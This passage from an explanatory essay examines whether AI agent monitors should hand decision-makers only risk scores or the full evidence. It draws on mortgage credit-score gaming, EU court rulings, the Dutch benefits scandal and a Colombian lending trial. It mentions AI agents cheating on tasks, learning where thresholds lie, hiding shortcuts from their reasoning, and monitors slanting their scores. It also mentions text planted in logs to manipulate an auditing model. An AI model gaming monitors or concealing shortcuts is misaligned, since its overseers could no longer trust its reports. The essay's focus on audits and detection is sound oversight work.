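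*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That would reduce the problem, provided the tests look for cheating in the work itself and not only in what the models write about it.

### What happened with credit scores

Mortgage lending is the best-measured example of people changing their behaviour around a score. Before the 2008 financial crisis, American lenders often sold their loans to investors, who saw a credit score and a few other recorded facts about each borrower. Lenders could also learn things that never reached the investors, such as whether a borrower's job was secure. The lender resembles a monitor in AI oversight, and the investors resemble a decision-maker who sees only a summary.

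*Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2010) compared borrowers just above and just below a credit score of 620, the cutoff above which loans were easier to sell. A borrower with a score of 621 should be slightly safer than one with 619. But among loans with limited paperwork, those just above the cutoff defaulted about 10% to 25% more often. Keys and colleagues concluded that lenders checked borrowers less carefully when they expected to sell the loan.

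Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, dispute that explanation. They argue that lenders followed a rule of thumb and scrutinized applicants below 620 more closely, whether or not they planned to sell the loan. On either account, loans just above the cutoff received less scrutiny and performed worse than those just below it, even though their scores made them look slightly safer.

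Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The Failure of Models that Predict Failure*, studied how this affected statistical models of default. As lenders sold more of their loans, the interest rates they charged came to depend almost entirely on facts investors could see. Lenders had less reason to collect or use anything else. Among borrowers who looked the same on paper, those who received loans became riskier in ways the paperwork didn't record. A model based on earlier loans then predicted too few defaults, especially among borrowers for whom the unrecorded information mattered most.

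The model failed even though nobody had altered its formula or falsified its inputs. A monitor could fail the same way if its developer trains it using only the score it passes on. For example, it might stop checking whether a payee is genuine if that check rarely changed the score in training. The parallel isn't exact, because lenders earned money from each loan they sold, while a monitor has no similar incentive to approve payments unless its training creates one.

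### Recalibration

To recalibrate a monitor, a developer collects recent cases, finds out which were dangerous, and replaces each score with the share of cases at that score that were dangerous. In the bank example, Replacement A's 0.75 would become 0.50 and Replacement B's 0.65 would become 0.90. The old threshold of 0.70 would then work again.

When danger is rare, this requires checking many cases. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.8% of the cases in a low-scoring group are dangerous, someone would have to check about 375 of them and find none dangerous. CASCADE shows another obstacle. Its logged scores had already been adjusted relative to the threshold, and the score behind each decision was missing.

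Recalibration also can't restore distinctions that the monitor has lost. If an agent learns to make dangerous actions score 0.1, the developer can reinterpret 0.1 as, say, a 5% chance of danger, but those actions will still get the same score as safe ones.

### Spot checks against the raw evidence

Random spot checks can reveal a change in what scores mean or a monitor that slants its reports, if they include low-scoring cases. In the scheme that Zhou and colleagues tested, an agent's report didn't affect its chance of being audited, and auditors could also check agents that weren't selected. If they had checked only the selected agents, the others could have misreported without risk.

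Sparse audits make the payments erratic. Zhou and colleagues audited each report with 10% probability and multiplied each result by ten to keep the average incentive the same. The payments then varied 15 to 30 times as much as with full auditing, and more than half of the rounds had no audit. A monitor that learns from such irregular feedback may learn slowly or not at all.

An easier check is to look for scores that bunch just below the threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.70, and 300 cases score between 0.66 and 0.70 but only 100 score between 0.70 and 0.74. Either the monitor is lowering some scores to keep them under the threshold or agents have learned where the threshold is, and reviewers should read some of the 300. Keys and colleagues made a similar comparison around 620. This check can raise a first suspicion without verified outcomes.

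For rare dangers, an oversight team can plant cases whose answers it already knows. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds shortcuts into coding tasks so that software can detect whether an agent has used them, without anyone having to judge the agent's intentions. An oversight team could keep a similar set of dangerous records and run them through the monitor after every update. Had the bank done this, it would have discovered immediately that payments that used to score 0.90 now scored 0.65. Planted cases work less well if the agent or monitor can recognize them as tests.

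### Separate ownership of thresholds

A firm could give control of the threshold to someone who isn't responsible for reducing interruptions. That person would need an estimate of how many more dangers the system would miss before approving a change. They would also have to control automatic adjustments like RATION's, perhaps allowing a limit to rise only after a person confirms that an alarm was false.

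The case for separate ownership of the threshold rests on incentives, not on trials in AI oversight, and the lending evidence suggests its benefits are limited. The 620 credit score cutoff grew out of guidelines from Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two large buyers of mortgages. Individual lenders couldn't change the cutoff, but they still changed how carefully they checked borrowers on either side of it. Separate ownership can keep a threshold from drifting, but a stable and well-known threshold may be easier to game.

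### Problems that full evidence would share

Full evidence helps most when a monitor slants its reports, because the decision-maker can compare the score with the record. It also helps when the monitor is replaced, provided the decision-maker reads the evidence instead of relying on the score. But if the decision-maker is a language model, replacing it can change the tolerance for risk, and there may be no explicit threshold to correct.

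People's standards can drift too, even when they see the raw evidence. Anthropic's testers could read every command, but they still developed approval fatigue without anyone changing a setting. A change to a numerical threshold is at least easy to log.

Showing the full record wouldn't settle how to count cases sent for review, because any system with three possible outcomes has that problem. It also wouldn't have helped the mortgage investors much if lenders had already stopped collecting the missing information.

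The Gemini result is a problem for raw evidence as much as for scores. The model's reasoning is part of the full record, so a person reading it would also have found fewer mentions of shortcuts. The remaining signs were in the solutions, and a reader would have noticed them only by examining the work closely. Efroni warns that both people and language models can be unreliable at this.

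## Can a decision made on a score be audited and contested?

When a system blocks an action, an auditor can use the score and threshold to check whether the system followed its own rule. But the auditor needs the evidence behind the score to judge whether the action deserved to be blocked.

In the invoice example, the monitor gave the electrician's payment a score of 0.82. Suppose the rule was to hold any payment that scored 0.70 or more. An auditor who has the score, the threshold and the version of the rule can confirm at once that the system should have held the payment. Software could run the same check on 100,000 decisions in minutes.

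Suppose the electrician really had changed banks, and the white line was a harmless footer. The system followed its rule and held a legitimate payment. The score is 0.82 either way, so the auditor needs the email and the firm's payment history to discover the mistake.

Even the simpler check fails if the log, like CASCADE's, leaves out the score that determined the outcome.

### What the log keeps

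A system can log raw evidence without showing it to the decision-maker. For example, a decision-making model can receive only a score and three flags while software copies the whole session into a log that the model can't open. An auditor can read the evidence later, and any text planted in the session never reaches the model. The need for audits is therefore a reason to store raw evidence, but not to show it to the decision-maker.

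The log also has to record what the decision-maker saw, because an auditor who reads the full session afterwards knows more than the decision-maker did. A bookkeeper who saw a score of 0.30 and approved the payment wasn't careless just because the stored email contains a line of white text.

To rebuild a decision, an auditor needs:

- the proposed action in full, including the amount and the account
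- the material the monitor read, and where each part came from
- the monitor's version, instructions and settings
- the score and flags, both as the monitor produced them and as the decision-maker received them
- the threshold and the version of the rule at that moment
- anything else the decision-maker saw
- the decision, its time, and who or what made it, with a reason for any override
- what happened afterwards, if anyone found out.

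Rule versions are easy to record when the rules are in a file, as in *Policy Cards*. The monitor's output also needs to be stored, because an auditor may not be able to reproduce it. A language model may score the same session differently on a second run, and its developer may have retired it by the time of the audit.

*Article 14 at runtime*, a 2026 post on an EU discussion site, argues that an agent needs a record like this for each action, linking the action to the agent, the decision and the evidence. Its example is an agent with permission to read, export and delete data. Each call looks harmless alone, but together they can amount to theft. Remy Wehrung, replying to the post, objected that records of actions don't explain why somebody gave the agent all three permissions in the first place. A log could also record who granted each permission and for what purpose.

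### Records that reveal later edits

A log is weak evidence if its owner can change it undetected. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a system that intercepts an agent's tool calls before they run. It allows each call, blocks it or holds it for human review, and records the decision in a log that reveals tampering.

The log uses SHA-256, a standard function that turns any piece of data into a short fingerprint. Changing a single character of the data produces a completely different fingerprint. Each record's fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

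fingerprint of record n = SHA-256(record n, fingerprint of record n − 1)

Suppose somebody changes the score in record 500 from 0.82 to 0.62. Record 500 no longer matches its fingerprint. If they recalculate that fingerprint, record 501 no longer matches its own, and so on to the end of the log. Aegis also signs each record with the agent's secret key, so an outsider who recalculates every fingerprint still can't produce valid signatures.

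Whoever holds the keys can still rewrite and re-sign every record, and anyone who can delete the newest records leaves a shorter chain that still looks valid. A firm can guard against both by sending the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every day. The chain also can't show that a record was true when Aegis wrote it, or that the log is complete. Aegis doesn't cover tool calls that bypass its software.

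Yuan and colleagues tested how well Aegis judges tool calls. It blocked all 48 attacks in a set they had assembled and wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls. All six were legitimate database queries in which the use of the word OR matched a known attack pattern. The rule worked as written each time, so a reviewer could recognize the error only by reading the query. When Aegis holds a call, the reviewer sees its full arguments along with the risk signals, and can spot such mistakes before they cause long delays.

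### The costs of a full log

Storage is usually the smallest cost of keeping raw logs. At the median log size in the Caper experiments, 100,000 logs would take up about 6 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

Privacy is a harder problem. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires personal data to be limited to what is necessary for its purpose, kept in identifiable form no longer than that purpose requires, and held securely. A full session can include emails from people who don't know that an agent read them.

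The chain exposes every change, so the usual way to allow such material to be deleted is to keep it in a separate store and put only its fingerprint in the chain. The firm can then delete the material without breaking the chain. But the fingerprint can still reveal a deleted eight-digit account number, because a computer can quickly fingerprint all 100 million possible numbers and find the one that matches. The firm should therefore add a long random value to each item before fingerprinting it, and delete that value along with the item.

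Deleting the sessions that the monitor allowed would save space and protect privacy, but the firm would lose every session in which the monitor missed a danger. It would be better to keep everything for a few months, and to keep blocked cases, escalated cases and a random sample for longer.

The log is also a security risk. It may contain passwords, and text planted in it can manipulate a language model that later helps with the audit. That model should have no tools that could do harm.

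### When the score is itself the decision

In 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on an arrangement in which one company produces a score and another acts on it. The case, *C‑634/21*, is usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved.

SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay and sent the results to lenders. After a lender turned down a woman's loan application, she asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but treated the factors and their weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lenders made the actual decisions.

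Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and significantly affect a person. The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The CJEU was concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not owe the applicant an explanation, and the bank generally couldn't give one because it didn't have the information. A decision-maker who receives only a risk score generally couldn't explain it either, for the same reason.

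Under the ruling, such scoring is prohibited unless it is necessary for a contract, authorized by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The person must also be able to give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. In practice, that human needs access to the evidence, because someone who sees only the score has no basis for changing the result.

Most blocked agent actions fall outside this ruling, since stopping an agent from editing a file rarely has a significant effect on anyone. The ruling could matter to a company whose monitor scores lead banks to freeze people's accounts. That company probably couldn't avoid responsibility by saying it only supplies a number. The CJEU didn't say how heavily a decision-maker must rely on a score for the score to count as the decision, but this seems less likely when a reviewer reads the evidence and often disagrees with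 the score.

### An explanation that matches the decision

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) sets out what explanation people are owed for an automated decision. A mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked why, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". It also disclosed a score that showed very good credit.

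The CJEU held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. If the score she received was not the one used for the refusal, the company had to explain how it had arrived at the one it used. This is a strong practical reason to log exactly what the monitor sent, since a score recalculated months later may not be the one that led to the refusal.

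The CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell a person how far different data would have changed the result. For example, a customer whose payment was held might learn that it would have gone through if they had paid that account before. To check this, someone would need the stored input and a working copy of the same monitor, so that they could change that one fact and run the monitor again.

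If a company thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The owner of a monitor might also worry that attackers would learn from explanations how to avoid it, a problem the judgment doesn't address.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (2024) adds duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, but most of these duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them shortly before they were due to start on 2 August 2026. The dates below come from *Article 113* of the amended Act and cover stand-alone systems for uses listed in Annex III.

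| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 |
| 14 | The people overseeing the system must be able to interpret its output, override it and stop it | 2 December 2027 |
| 19 and 26 | The provider and the deployer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months | 2 December 2027 |
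| 86 | The deployer must explain the system's role in a decision, and the decision's main elements, to a person it significantly affects | Uncertain |

For high-risk AI built into products, the date is 2 August 2028, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from the EU's diplomatic service.

It is uncertain when Article 86 starts to apply, because it is in a different chapter from the other articles and the clause that postpones them doesn't mention it. Under the general rule, it would have applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful that anyone can rely on it before then.

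Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* points out that the duty to explain falls on the deployer, the organization that uses the system, and that the provider has to supply the information the deployer needs. Article 86 thus addresses the gap in the SCHUFA case by making the user of the score answerable, whereas the CJEU made its producer answerable.

None of these articles plainly requires the decision-maker to see raw evidence. Article 12 doesn't plainly require the log to keep that evidence either, except for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Their logs must record the input that led to each match and who checked the result. A firm might therefore comply with a log that lets an auditor check whether a system followed its rule but not whether its decisions were right.

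Many monitors of AI agents won't count as high-risk. Annex III covers credit scoring, for example, but exempts financial fraud detection, which is roughly what the monitor in the invoice example does.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority's treatment of parents who claimed childcare benefits shows what can happen when neither caseworkers nor parents can see why an application received its score. From 2013, the authority scored applications with a risk model trained on past cases, and caseworkers reviewed those with the highest scores. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the caseworkers received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

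The model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that this use was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and related violations. A caseworker who saw only that an application was high-risk couldn't have known that nationality had raised the score, and so had no reason to discount it.

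Parents couldn't see the reasons either. Some who asked for their files received almost entirely blacked-out pages. Officials wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters or pursued them for money, and many had to repay tens of thousands of euros. Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. A parliamentary inquiry published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), in December 2020, and the Dutch government resigned the following month.

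The risk model caused only part of this harm. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, without needing a score. Officials treated the law as all or nothing, so a parent who had made a small mistake or failed to pay a small part of the costs could be made to repay a whole year's benefit. The country's highest administrative court accepted that reading until 2019. Many of these decisions would have passed an audit that checked only whether officials had followed the rules. Showing caseworkers the reasons for a score might have exposed the use of nationality sooner, but it wouldn't have changed the repayment rule.

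### Credit committees that expected a score

Scores can also make decision-makers easier to supervise. *The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) reports a randomized trial at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that lends to small businesses. At each branch, a committee that included the loan officer and the branch manager discussed applications. If they couldn't decide, they referred the case to a more expensive regional manager or sent the officer to collect more information.

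The bank had a new credit score, calculated entirely from information that loan officers already collected. For four months, at eight branches, the researchers randomly assigned each application to one of three groups:

| What the committee saw | Applications | Committee reached a decision |
|---|---|---|
| The application file | 335 | 89.0% |
| The file and the score | 563 | 93.1% |
| The file, then the score after a provisional decision | 523 | 95.0% |

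After adjusting for differences between applications, Paravisini and Schoar found that committees with a score decided 4.6 percentage points more of their cases, which cut undecided cases by about 40%. They also spent 16% longer on each application.

The last group shows why. Before seeing the score, its committees decided 3.9 percentage points more of their cases than committees without scores, and the gap rose to 5.2 points afterwards. About three-quarters of the increase therefore came from knowing that a score was coming, though the estimate is imprecise. Committees almost never changed a provisional decision after seeing the score.

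Paravisini and Schoar can't say exactly why expecting a score had this effect. Members may have wanted to look competent when the score appeared, or felt safer deciding because the score could later help justify their choice. The effect may have been larger than the trial suggests. In the first month, committees with scores decided about 8 percentage points more cases, but the gap disappeared by the third month, apparently because committees had learned to estimate the score themselves.

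Making more decisions doesn't necessarily improve their quality, and the randomized comparison found no significant change in defaults. The share of loans that defaulted fell by 1.2 percentage points relative to similar branches outside the trial, but that result is only weakly significant. Committees also rejected almost nobody, so the trial provides little evidence about catching rare dangers.

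The Colombian committees had all the information that went into the score, while the Dutch caseworkers didn't know what had raised a score. The trial therefore supports adding a score to the evidence but not replacing the evidence with one.

An oversight team could copy the third group's procedure. A reviewer would read the session record and enter a provisional decision before seeing the monitor's score. The log would then hold two separate judgements of each action, and a supervisor could start with the cases where they disagree. If a reviewer handled 1,000 cases and strongly disagreed with the score in 40, a supervisor spending five minutes on each could read those 40 in a little over three hours, while reading all 1,000 would take about 83 hours. The supervisor would also need to check a random sample of the rest, because the reviewer and the monitor can make the same mistake.

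Supervision of this kind can also make reviewers too cautious. If supervisors question only the release of high-scoring actions, a reviewer can avoid being questioned by blocking all of them. Supervisors should therefore question wrongful blocks as well.
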